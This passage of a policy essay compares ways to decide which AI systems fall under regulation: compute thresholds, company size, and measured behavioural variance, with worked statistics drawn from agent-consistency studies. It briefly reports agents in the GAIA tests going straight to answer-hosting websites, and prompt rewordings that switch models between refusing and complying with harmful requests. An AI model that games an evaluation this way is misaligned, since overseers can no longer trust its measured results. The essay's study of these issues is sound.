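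Meanwhile, the compute that developers use grows about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler, so ordinary models eventually exceed a threshold that legislators set for exceptional ones. A legal briefing on JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more models that don't warrant regulation while also missing more that do.

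Heim and Koessler accept that more efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold, and that regulators have a reason to raise it if models just above it turn out to be harmless or small firms start to cross it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says a federal official could raise the act's thresholds by rule, but it mentions no power to lower them. A power only to raise thresholds would suit a law about the leading companies, but it would not help a regulator follow a dangerous ability as it spread to cheaper models.

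Like Khlaaf, Cohere holds that risk depends on use, and it compares compute thresholds to judging the danger of electricity by wattage alone. Heim and Koessler agree that most AI rules should not depend on compute. Instead of compute thresholds, Cohere suggests scrutinising the models that score highest on regularly updated benchmarks. This approach would keep pace with progress but, like any capability test, could be applied only once a model was finished.

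### Distillation and compute at run time

Distillation is a more direct way to stay under a compute threshold. A developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters writes a trillion tokens of training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this step uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on that text and 9 trillion other tokens, which takes another 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if a regulator counts both steps, as the EU's preamble suggests, the total is less than a third of the EU threshold.

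The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The 2026 definitions omit distillation. The rewrite brought New York into line with California, which makes compliance easier, but it removed the provision that dealt most directly with a known gap.

A developer can also improve results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, worked this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Within months, o3-mini matched the full o1 in both subjects, and its training probably also took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Newer models have overtaken all three, but these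 cases show that a model can be among the most capable of its time at some tasks and still fall below a compute threshold. A company can also run dozens of small models together, and no current threshold counts them as a group.

Transformer suggests counting run-time compute as well. Producing one answer takes far less compute than training, but all of a popular model's answers together can take far more, so a total would mostly measure popularity. Compute per task would be a better indicator of ability, but customers can often choose how much to use, so the developer could not know the figure before release.

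### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that build the most advanced models rather than sorting the models themselves. Their trigger would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI, a figure they offer only as an illustration.

Supporters of regulating AI companies rather than individual models compare the companies with banks. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because the manufacturer's later actions don't normally make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. A bank's products, however, can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. An AI developer resembles a bank because it keeps changing its models and the software around them.

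Some of the dangers do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's security. A developer might combine a capable agent that has little biological knowledge with a weaker model that has a great deal. A rule about individual models would miss these risks or cover only part of them. A company-based rule also avoids having to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company can report on all its models at regular intervals.

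Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue against using dangerous abilities as the trigger because it gives developers a reason not to look for them. A company that is already covered because of its spending has less to gain by not looking.

The trigger would still require an official to judge breadth, this time from a company's accounts, because the sample text counts only research towards models that can perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks". A company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that such a scheme would be obvious because few firms could plausibly be at the frontier.

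Whether a law measures a company's size by revenue or by spending affects which developers it covers. A start-up with billions from investors but no revenue could train a frontier model and still avoid California's fuller duties. The FRONTIER Act lowers the revenue threshold to $50 million, but a developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to count as large, so the same start-up would still be excluded. A test of spending alone would include it. It seems unfortunate that the bill counts money for security and evaluation as spending (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), because a company just below the spending threshold could cross it by spending more on safety.

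### Small companies and open models

Company size is a poor guide to danger when the danger comes from a small company. A firm of ten people could spend little money to download an open-weight model, train it further on data about pathogens and publish the result. The firm would probably not be a "frontier developer" under California's definition, even if the original model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, because the definition refers to computing power that "the person has used". The company that trained the original model may be covered, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

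Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and write that "we do not have any very good answer". If only a few firms built such models, a separate company-based rule might work. Otherwise, governments might have to restrict who can possess or use powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard such restrictions as a serious threat to liberty and doubt they would work without international cooperation. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack. California's legislature also stated in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it may then need to legislate again.

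For the protein-design model, a compute threshold could work better than a company-size test if legislators set it for that kind of model. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold, and it applied to small companies too. Cohere warned that a developer could stay outside the category by keeping the share of biological data low. That would be easy for the developer of a general model but difficult for a company selling a specialised protein model, because its product depends on that data.

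## Measured behavioural variance as the trigger

A law could require closer oversight of AI systems whose behaviour varies more when they are given the same case repeatedly. For example, a chatbot might rank a job applicant third on Monday and thirtieth on Tuesday, given the same application and instructions. An evaluator can measure this variance by running the system many times. Training compute and company size do not indicate whether a system will treat the same case the same way twice.

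### Four kinds of variance

A system's behaviour can vary between repeated runs, between rewordings of a request, between settings and between versions.

Repeated runs differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, according to Rabanser and colleagues, partly because rounding errors change with the load on the servers. They give the example of an airline's customer-service agent that, given the same request and policy five times, approves a refund three times and refuses it twice.

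Rewording can have a similar effect. An agent might understand "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan". Such differences also affect safety. Levy and Perl cite research by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes to the form of a prompt switched leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests, at rates of 5 to 20 per cent.

An AI system's behaviour can depend heavily on its setting. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop from a vending machine. An improved version did much better than the original in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

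Providers keep updating their models. An employer that tested a chatbot in March may be using a different model in June without having changed anything itself, and the March results may no longer apply.

### Variance within and between inputs

Some variation is exactly what a good system should produce. A lender's software ought to treat strong and weak applications differently, so a regulator has to separate that difference from inconsistency towards similar applications. The law of total variance does this:

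Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|X)] + Var(E[Y|X]).

Here Y is 1 if the system approves a request and 0 if it refuses, and X is the kind of request. E[Var(Y|X)] is the average variance among requests of the same kind. Var(E[Y|X]) is the variance of the approval rates across kinds.

Suppose a system receives three equally common kinds of request and approves them at rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with approval rate p is p(1 − p).

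| Kind of request | Approval rate | Variance within the kind | Squared distance from the mean rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Borderline | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.107 |

The total variance is 0.25. Of this, 0.107 reflects the system's ability to tell the three kinds apart, and 0.143 reflects inconsistency within each kind.

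A legal threshold would have to apply to the variance in a system's decisions within each kind of request, because total variance can be the same for a system that follows a clear rule and one that tosses a coin. Any system that approves half of all requests has a total variance of 0.25. All of that variance lies between the kinds of request if the system follows a clear rule, but within them if it tosses a coin.

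The same formula applies to rewordings if X stands for the wording and the facts of the case stay fixed. The variance between inputs is then unwanted too, because an applicant's chances should not depend on whether the recruiter typed "shortlist" or "pick".

### The case for regulating unpredictability

Testing works best on systems that behave consistently. If a system always handles a certain case badly, one test of that case will reveal the fault, but if it does so only occasionally, it may pass many tests in a row. Capability tests can likewise miss an ability that a model shows only occasionally. A good record also gives the people who rely on an inconsistent system little idea of when it will fail.

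*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. It describes six hypothetical systems for driving cars, each of which succeeds on 62.5 per cent of journeys. One has trouble with winding roads and another with fog, so their owners can avoid using them in those conditions. Two others fail in no obvious pattern, so their owners can't predict which journeys will fail.

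The paper connects predictability to several things a legal system needs. Liability usually requires that someone could have foreseen the harm, which is hard to prove when a system's mistakes follow no pattern. Human control also depends on predictability, because a supervisor has to know when to step in.

A system can be unpredictable without any variance between runs. It might give identical answers every time, yet fail in a pattern too complicated to spot. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore defines unpredictability relative to a particular set of forecasting methods and a budget. More effort may find the pattern, but it cannot remove randomness between runs. If a system succeeds 70 per cent of the time on a given input, the best possible forecast is 0.7, and the average squared error of that forecast is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is also the variance within the input. In the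 example of the three kinds of request, even someone who knew all three approval rates would have an average squared error of 0.143. Variance within inputs is the part of unpredictability that study cannot remove, so it is reasonable for a regulator to measure it.

The policy argument is therefore that a system whose behaviour is too variable for tests to establish how it will act should be monitored more closely in use, whatever its provider calls it. New York's employers and Tesla could escape rules by how they described their tools, but describing a system differently would not change its variance score.

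Rabanser and colleagues support part of this argument. They want reliability requirements to rise with a system's autonomy, because an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful when a person checks its work but unacceptable when no one does. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety for moving an agent from trial to full use. These are conditions for using an agent, so another rule would still have to determine which agents need to meet them.

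Greater accuracy might make the question less important, since a system that never fails is perfectly consistent. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that autonomous systems in high-stakes work would need to be 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accurate before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level, but acknowledge they could be wrong.

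### Consistency tests of AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts online and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that had no known errors. Each model attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers also gave the models five rewordings of each task, some with typing errors and abbreviations, and changed the format of the data the agents received. In another test, one in five calls to outside software could fail.

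Their measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. For each task, this equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), which converts the variance in outcomes, p(1 − p), into a score from 0 to 1. A task that an agent completes in all five runs, or in none, scores 1, while a task that it completes in four of the five scores 0.36.

The airline-task results for two OpenAI models come from two pages that the Princeton researchers published online, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

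| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Robustness to changed data formats | 0.894 | 0.919 |

Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points and outcome consistency by 0.034. With only 26 tasks, a change from five successes to four on a single task moves the consistency score by 0.025, so the gain in consistency is too small to mean much. OpenAI has since released more capable models, and these results do not show whether those models are more consistent.

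GPT-5.5's perfect score for rewording is also weaker evidence of consistency than it looks. The measure divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. A model that failed ten tasks it had passed before rewording, but passed ten others it had failed, would still score 1. A regulator concerned with equal treatment would need to compare the results task by task.

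Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports outcome consistency ranging from 0.55 to 0.87 across all 15 agents. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Agents tended to choose similar actions from one run to the next but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

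The measure has already changed once. The original formula gave a score of zero to any task whose five runs did not all end the same way, so four successes out of five scored no better than three. Four readers noticed the mistake, and Princeton published the corrected formula with the final version of the paper. A company just above a legal threshold based on the old formula would have had good grounds to sue.

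Even the corrected score depends on the number of runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because five coin tosses can't split evenly. With 100 runs it would score about 0.01. A law would have to fix the number of runs along with the threshold.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A consistency score does not show how much of a system's error comes from inconsistency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, answer that question by dividing error into two parts:

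error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance.

Suppose two systems each decide a claim that should be approved (coded as 1). The first approves it in 70 per cent of runs, which gives a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21, so variance accounts for 70 per cent of its error of 0.3. The second approves it in only 10 per cent of runs. It is wrong more often but more consistent, with a squared bias of 0.81 and a variance of 0.09, so variance accounts for 10 per cent of its error of 0.9.

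Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, generally with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about how an AI system should behave. Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which might explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance still accounted for a larger share of errors in the long attempts, although they were about as accurate as the short ones.

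In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

These models are several generations old, and the tasks mostly had known correct answers. If the results hold for newer systems, variance matters most for agents that work for hours without supervision, and a test of short questions would underestimate it. The imagined frontier model that writes code and runs experiments for its developer would be an obvious candidate for longer tests. But Hägele and colleagues also warn that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective, bias could come to outweigh variance as the model improves. A variance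 trigger would then become less likely to apply to the model as it grew more dangerous.

### Levy and Perl's certificate

Levy and Perl propose a way to turn measurements of this kind into a legal decision. A public authority first chooses a tolerated failure rate, δ, and a set of input variations, ε, such as glare on a camera lens or different phrasings of a question. The choice of δ is a judgement about how much risk society should accept. The authority needs the developer's help to define the variations, because they should match what the system will meet in use.

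The developer then tests the system with two statistical tools. The first, RoMA, takes one input, makes many slightly altered copies and records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, RoMA can calculate how often an alteration would raise the system's confidence in a wrong answer above a set level. The second, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the resulting upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ.

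Anyone with access to the system's confidence scores could repeat the test without seeing the model's parameters, which is an advantage over relying on documents that describe the developer's procedures. But Rabanser and colleagues note that providers of leading language models do not normally give customers these scores, so a regulator would probably have to demand them.

The method's formal guarantee depends on the scores following a bell curve. For language models with random typing errors in their input, the scores often don't, even after the transformation. Levy and Perl report that the estimates can still be good. In one comparison, RoMA estimated that a model would withstand 94.44 per cent of the errors, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61 per cent. The difference of 0.17 percentage points is small, but it would exceed the tolerated failure rate if the authority had set that at 0.1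 per cent.

When the assumption fails, Levy and Perl offer two alternatives. The developer can test every possible variation, which quickly becomes impractical, or narrow the set of variations until the scores satisfy the assumption, and mark the rest as uncertified. They suggest, for example, testing words of similar meaning instead of typing errors. The mathematics would then hold, but customers would still make typing errors, which the certificate would not cover.

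Their worked example is a car's emergency braking system. They divide the tolerated failure rate among three problems (glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise) and weight each by how often it occurs. With invented figures, suppose glare affects 10 per cent of images and causes failure in 0.2 per cent of those, scratches affect 1 per cent and cause failure in 3 per cent, and noise affects all images and causes failure in 0.01 per cent. The total failure rate is

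0.1 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.0001 = 0.0006.

Scratches contribute half of it, although they are the rarest problem, so the developer should probably deal with them first. Levy and Perl use the braking case to demonstrate the procedure and report no measurements from a real vehicle. The certificate covers only accidental variation, not deliberate attacks.

Under this scheme a system must be tested again whenever its developer materially changes it or its conditions of use change. This deals directly with variance between versions, but it adds the work of repeating the tests.

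### The number of trials

Establishing that a system rarely fails takes many trials. If a system fails with probability p, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is about 0.001, the chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure is about 5 per cent, so that result gives 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

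Levy and Perl calculate their margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that works for almost any pattern of results but is very cautious. For a margin of 0.1 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, it requires about 1.5 million trials. They acknowledge that this caution could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

The braking system's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours comes from aviation. Testing to a margin that small at the proposed 99 per cent confidence would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ trials by Hoeffding's inequality, which would take 73 years on a computer running a billion tests a second. An authority would also have to convert between aviation's failures per hour and the test's failures per image. The scheme looks practical for tolerated failure rates of around one in a thousand, but not for the rates required in aviation.

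Costs vary just as widely. The imagined hiring classifier could process 3,000 applications in minutes, but the same number of trials could be prohibitively expensive for an agent that takes hours over each task. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of solving the Zero Energy cyber test was $168 a run, so 3,000 runs at that rate would cost about $500,000.

A trigger based on measured variance needs a rule for systems that nobody has tested enough. If the law presumes that these systems vary too much, small companies will face extra oversight because they cannot afford the tests to show otherwise. If it presumes that they are consistent, providers will have a reason not to test them.

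### Consistency in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes consistency a requirement for high-risk systems rather than a trigger for regulation. As Gardhouse and colleagues set out, Article 15 requires these systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must declare the accuracy levels in the instructions, and systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Article 15 does not cover a chatbot outside the high-risk category, however erratic its behaviour.

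Behavioural variance also does not determine which systems fall under the frontier AI laws of California and New York, Colorado's law on consequential decisions or the rules for automated vehicles. Some narrower rule may use it, but legislators have not adopted it as a general test of scope.

Article 15 may not require what most people would understand by consistency. As worded, it requires the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to stay consistent. A system that was right about 80 per cent of applicants every month could arguably comply even if it misjudged a different fifth of them each time it ran. The article seems better suited to catching a decline after an update than different answers to the same question.

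Gardhouse and colleagues consider accuracy and consistency poor measures for AI agents. Measuring accuracy requires a standard of correctness, which many tasks lack. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, for instance, must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. They think robustness is closer to the real concern. But in the housing example, consistency is easier to measure than accuracy, because an official can check whether two identical households receive the same decision without knowing which decision is right.

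Technical standards could make the requirement more precise. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a test of an AI system should count as reproducible if the measured properties stay stable, even when the exact outputs differ. Laboratories would start with fixed settings, then introduce controlled changes and report how much the results vary across runs and types of hardware. They also argue that a general standard can define the test but not how much variance is tolerable. A rate of missed cases that is acceptable in moderating online comments could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so each sector needs its own limit.

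### Consistent harm and harmless variety

A system can do harm in the same way every time. A hiring classifier that rejects everyone with a gap in their employment history has no variance between runs, and it may shut out thousands of parents and people who have been ill. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score well on consistency while pursuing the wrong goals. In their results, the least accurate of the 15 agents completed only 16.7 per cent of its tasks but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80, because it failed so consistently.

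Consistent faults are easier to find and correct once somebody looks for them, as a supporter of the variance trigger could point out, but a trigger based only on variance would give nobody a reason to look. It would also exempt the conventional classifier, which gives the same application the same score every time, while covering a chatbot that does the same job. High variance can justify extra oversight, but rules that apply for other reasons should still cover systems that behave consistently.

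Variety can also be harmless or even desirable. A story generator should tell different stories, and the imagined protein-design model is useful partly because it proposes many different sequences. One answer is to measure the property that matters instead of the text itself. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a language model that writes marketing speeches. Its customers want surprising wording, but they also want to know in advance that the speech will follow their outline and contain nothing offensive. A children's story generator could likewise score perfectly if every story were different and all were suitable for children. This works well for a product with a known use. For a general model, someone would first have to decide which properties matter, and they differ from one use to the next.

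### Frequent mistakes and grave ones

Variance in success and failure does not measure how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues compare two file-management agents that are both 80 per cent accurate. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent.

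A regulator could measure variance in losses instead. Suppose one agent makes a €10 mistake in half of its runs, and another makes a €1 million mistake once in 10,000 runs. If the regulator counts only success and failure, their variances are 0.25 and 0.0001, so the first agent looks far more erratic. The variances of their losses in euros are 25 and about 100 million, which reverses the order. The second agent also has the higher average loss per run, at €100 compared with €5.

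This solves the problem in theory, but the regulator must put a value on each kind of failure and estimate how often very rare ones happen. If an agent makes a €1 million mistake once in 10,000 runs, 3,000 trials would probably not include one. The measure would have the same weakness as the risk thresholds that Koessler and colleagues judged too unreliable to depend on.

### The choice of inputs

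A variance score depends on both the system and the inputs used to test it. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives the model an overall consistency score of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on the general-assistant tasks. With a threshold of 0.7, the same model would count as consistent or erratic depending on which test the regulator chose.

The mix of inputs affects the measured variance even within one test, as it did in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs. In the example of three kinds of request, the variance within kinds was 0.143 when all three were equally common. It would be 0.218 if borderline requests made up 80 per cent, and 0.106 if they made up 10 per cent. A provider could therefore halve its score by leaving out most of the difficult cases.

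The most damaging objection to a variance trigger is that it would depend on the system's domain, although it is meant to work whatever the system is for. Rabanser and colleagues explain that engineers normally define reliability for a known range of demands and conditions, but that an AI agent has no such range because it may meet any web page, software tool or instruction. Somebody therefore has to choose the test inputs. For a narrow system, the natural source is its operational design domain (ODD), which the provider helps to define.

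Regulators could make scores comparable by publishing standard test domains, such as customer service, hiring and software maintenance, and fixing the mixture of easy and hard cases in each. The same tests would apply to all general models. But those domains would again be a list of uses, and a model that was steady in all of them could still be erratic in a use that was not on the list.

### Cosmetic consistency

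A provider can lower the measured variance without improving its system. It could store the system's answers and repeat them when the same question comes up, lower the temperature for the test, or have the system refuse most requests.

Voting is a subtler way to reduce variance. Suppose a system approves a deserving claim in 40 per cent of runs. If the provider runs it 101 times and takes the majority decision, the claim succeeds only about 2 per cent of the time. The variance falls from 0.24 to about 0.02, but the error rate rises from 60 to 98 per cent. Hägele and colleagues found a milder effect when they averaged the probabilities from several of o4-mini's answers to science questions. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same.

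Better test design deals with most of these tricks. Stored answers do not help much with new wordings, so a test should include rewordings as well as repeats. The regulator should test the product with the settings that customers receive, keep some questions secret, and require both consistency and a minimum accuracy. Secrecy matters because, as Princeton reports, some agents in the GAIA tests went straight to websites that hosted the answers, and the researchers had to block those sites.

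If a system is usually right, a vote among several runs will correct many of its random mistakes, so a job applicant, for example, is less likely to be rejected by chance. A regulator should give the provider credit for this improvement, even if the method looks cosmetic, as long as the version customers use takes the same vote.

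## Combining triggers and the cases that divide them

No single trigger covers all five imagined test systems. The table below applies each trigger without statutory exceptions. It uses California and New York's compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and rests on the assumption that the protein model's designs would help someone make a toxin.

| Trigger | Robotaxi | Hiring classifier | General chatbot | Protein-design model | Unreleased frontier model |
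|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain or use | Caught | Caught | Unclear | Missed | Missed |
| Task breadth | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Dangerous capability | Missed | Missed | Unclear | Caught | Caught |
| Training compute | Missed | Missed | Unclear | Missed | Caught |
| Company size | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Behavioural variance | Unclear | Missed | Caught | Unclear | Unclear |

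Company size is unclear throughout because any of the five could belong to a start-up or a giant.

A recruiter can use the classifier or the chatbot for the same job, and a rejected applicant would have the same complaint about either. Yet triggers based on breadth and variance cover only the chatbot, while the classifier is the only one clearly covered by a trigger based on declared use. Colorado's law comes closest to treating the two alike because it depends on the decision rather than the product, although its exclusion for some natural-language tools may exempt the chatbot.

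Only a capability test covers the protein model. It has one task, no listed use and too little training compute to qualify, unless the compute threshold is lower for biological models, as it was in President Biden's order. Tests of breadth, capability and compute all cover the frontier model, but no list of risky uses includes writing code for the model's own developer. The frontier model's variance is unclear because nobody outside the company can run it.

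Triggers based on use and capability together cover four of the five cases. Adding a breadth trigger also covers the chatbot, but the light duties that suit such a trigger would do little for the rejected applicant.

### Three ways to combine triggers

Legislators can put triggers in sequence, so that a filter that is easy to apply selects the models that must take a more demanding test. Under *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a US licensing agency, only models that developers plan to train with more than 10²⁶ operations enter certification, which continues from the first design until after release. A sequence reduces false alarms and the amount of testing, but dangerous models that the filter misses are never tested. Koessler and colleagues stress that compute, capability and risk thresholds are not substitutes for one another, since each suits a different stage of the decision.

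Triggers can also be alternatives, so that meeting any one is enough. The EU's two routes to high-risk status are an example, as is the European Commission's power to designate a powerful model that falls below the compute threshold. Alternatives reduce misses, because a system goes unregulated only if it meets none of the triggers, but they also combine the false alarms of every trigger.

A law covers fewer systems if it requires them to meet every trigger rather than any one. California's fuller duties apply only to a developer that exceeds both 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. This exempts small companies and large ones with no frontier model, but it also exempts a well-funded start-up with no sales. It makes evasion easier too, since a company can avoid the duties by staying below either number.

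A sequence, in which a filter determines which models are tested, can place the heaviest duty on exactly the same models as a joint requirement, in which a model must meet both criteria. The sequence costs less because most models are never tested. Meeting the filter can also trigger a light duty, such as notification.

### A worked example with 1,000 models

Suppose a regulator faces 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous. A compute filter selects 18 of the dangerous models and 80 of the 980 harmless ones for testing. A capability test then flags 17 of the 18 dangerous models and 4 of the 80 harmless ones.

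Without the filter, the regulator would have to test all 1,000 models. At the same error rates, the test would flag about 19 of the 20 dangerous models (20 × 17/18) and 49 of the 980 harmless ones (980 × 4/80). A third design would apply the duty to any model that either the filter or the test flags.

| Design | Models tested | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed |
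|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then test | 98 | 17 | 4 | 3 |
| Test everything | 1,000 | 19 | 49 | 1 |
| Filter or test, either one enough | 902 | 20 | 125 | 0 |

With the filter, 81 per cent of the flagged models are dangerous, compared with 28 per cent when the regulator tests every model. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but the filter raises the share of dangerous models among those tested from 2 per cent to 18 per cent, so the test wrongly flags fewer harmless ones.

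Adding the filter means missing two additional dangerous models. If each test costs $100,000, the filter saves about $90 million, or $45 million for each additional miss. That saving is worthwhile if a missed model leads to some fraud, but far too small if it leads to an epidemic. How much the 49 false alarms matter also depends on the duty they trigger, since an unnecessary ban is much more serious than an unnecessary report.

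In practice, limited staff may force the regulator to combine triggers. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units. METR, a non-profit evaluator, employed 30 people and looked almost exclusively at the risks of frontier models acting as agents. The AI Office could not test 1,000 models thoroughly with the staff it had.

The arithmetic assumes that the filter keeps working, which is doubtful. Compute used to run a model does not count towards the filter, although *Beyond Training* notes that it can make a model more capable, at a cost sometimes comparable to that of a small training run. If the filter passed only 10 of the 20 dangerous models on to the test, the test would flag about 9 and the regulator would miss 11, of which a better test could catch only about one more.

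Distillation also weakens the filter. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, point out that a small model probably inherits some of the risks of the large model it was distilled from. The Commission's guidelines count the small model as part of the original only if the original provider did the distilling. The filter could therefore catch one of two nearly identical models and miss the other.

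Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as another simple threshold, which they consider harder to manipulate than compute. It would work for a popular chatbot but not for an unreleased frontier model, which has hardly any users. They also expect the compute threshold to matter less as the AI Office gains experience, because the companies whose models might pose systemic risk will probably remain few enough to assess individually. That is plausible if danger stays at the frontier, but if it spreads to hundreds of cheap models, the regulator will have more need of a filter, and compute will be a less reliable one.

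Random checks would probably miss the dangerous models. If the regulator tested 50 of the 902 models that the filter rejected, it would have only about a one in ten chance of catching at least one of the two dangerous ones. Warnings from researchers and incident reports would give it a much better idea of where to look, which is a reason to keep a power to designate models alongside any compute threshold.

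### Who owes which duty

Combined triggers need not place every duty on the same company. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes dividing duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, where capability means a company's ability to act on a risk.

Duties that depend on a model's breadth or dangerous abilities belong with its developer, who chose the architecture and training data, knows how much compute was used, and can foresee general dangers such as help with writing malware. Duties that depend on the operating domain fit the deployer better, because the deployer decides who uses the system, for what, and whether a person checks the results. The AI Act roughly follows this pattern. For example, it will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months so that somebody can trace a decision.

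Neither the model's developer nor the employer is an obvious choice to test a hiring product for variance. How consistently the product ranks applicants depends on the model, the stored instructions, the temperature setting and the way the software feeds in each CV. The developer may never have seen the product, and a small employer has nobody to run the trials. It makes more sense to give the job to whoever can test the finished system, usually the vendor that assembled it.

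That answer is harder to apply when an employer pastes job applications into a general chatbot. Only the employer has the finished system, because it wrote the instructions, but it is probably the party least able to test that system. A law could require the chatbot's provider to offer a tool that repeats a request many times and reports how much the answers differ. The employer would still have to use the tool, but would no longer need a statistician.

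Dividing duties among companies works only if they share information. A vendor needs to know when an update to the underlying model has made its test results out of date, and when something has gone wrong elsewhere. Yet Meyers and colleagues found that, for general-purpose models below the systemic-risk level, the AI Act does not require providers and the businesses that use their models to tell one another about serious incidents. Gardhouse and colleagues call the wider difficulty a "many-hands problem", in which several companies each control part of a product and none can see all of it. They also warn that software companies in the United States have sometimes made customers responsible for managing risks over which the customers had little practical control.

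### Agents that change task while running

AI agents are hard to regulate with any trigger applied only once, before sale, because an agent may work for minutes or days, and its task and setting can change along the way. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, observe that agents with the same underlying design can have very different duties in the EU. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meetings only has to meet transparency rules.

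One agent can do both routine office work and high-risk work. Suppose an AI office assistant summarises meetings on Monday. On Tuesday a manager tells it to clear the recruitment inbox, so it reads 40 applications, sends 35 rejections and books 5 interviews. On Wednesday it returns to meetings. Its training compute and the provider's description of it stayed the same throughout, but on Tuesday it did work that Annex III lists as high-risk.

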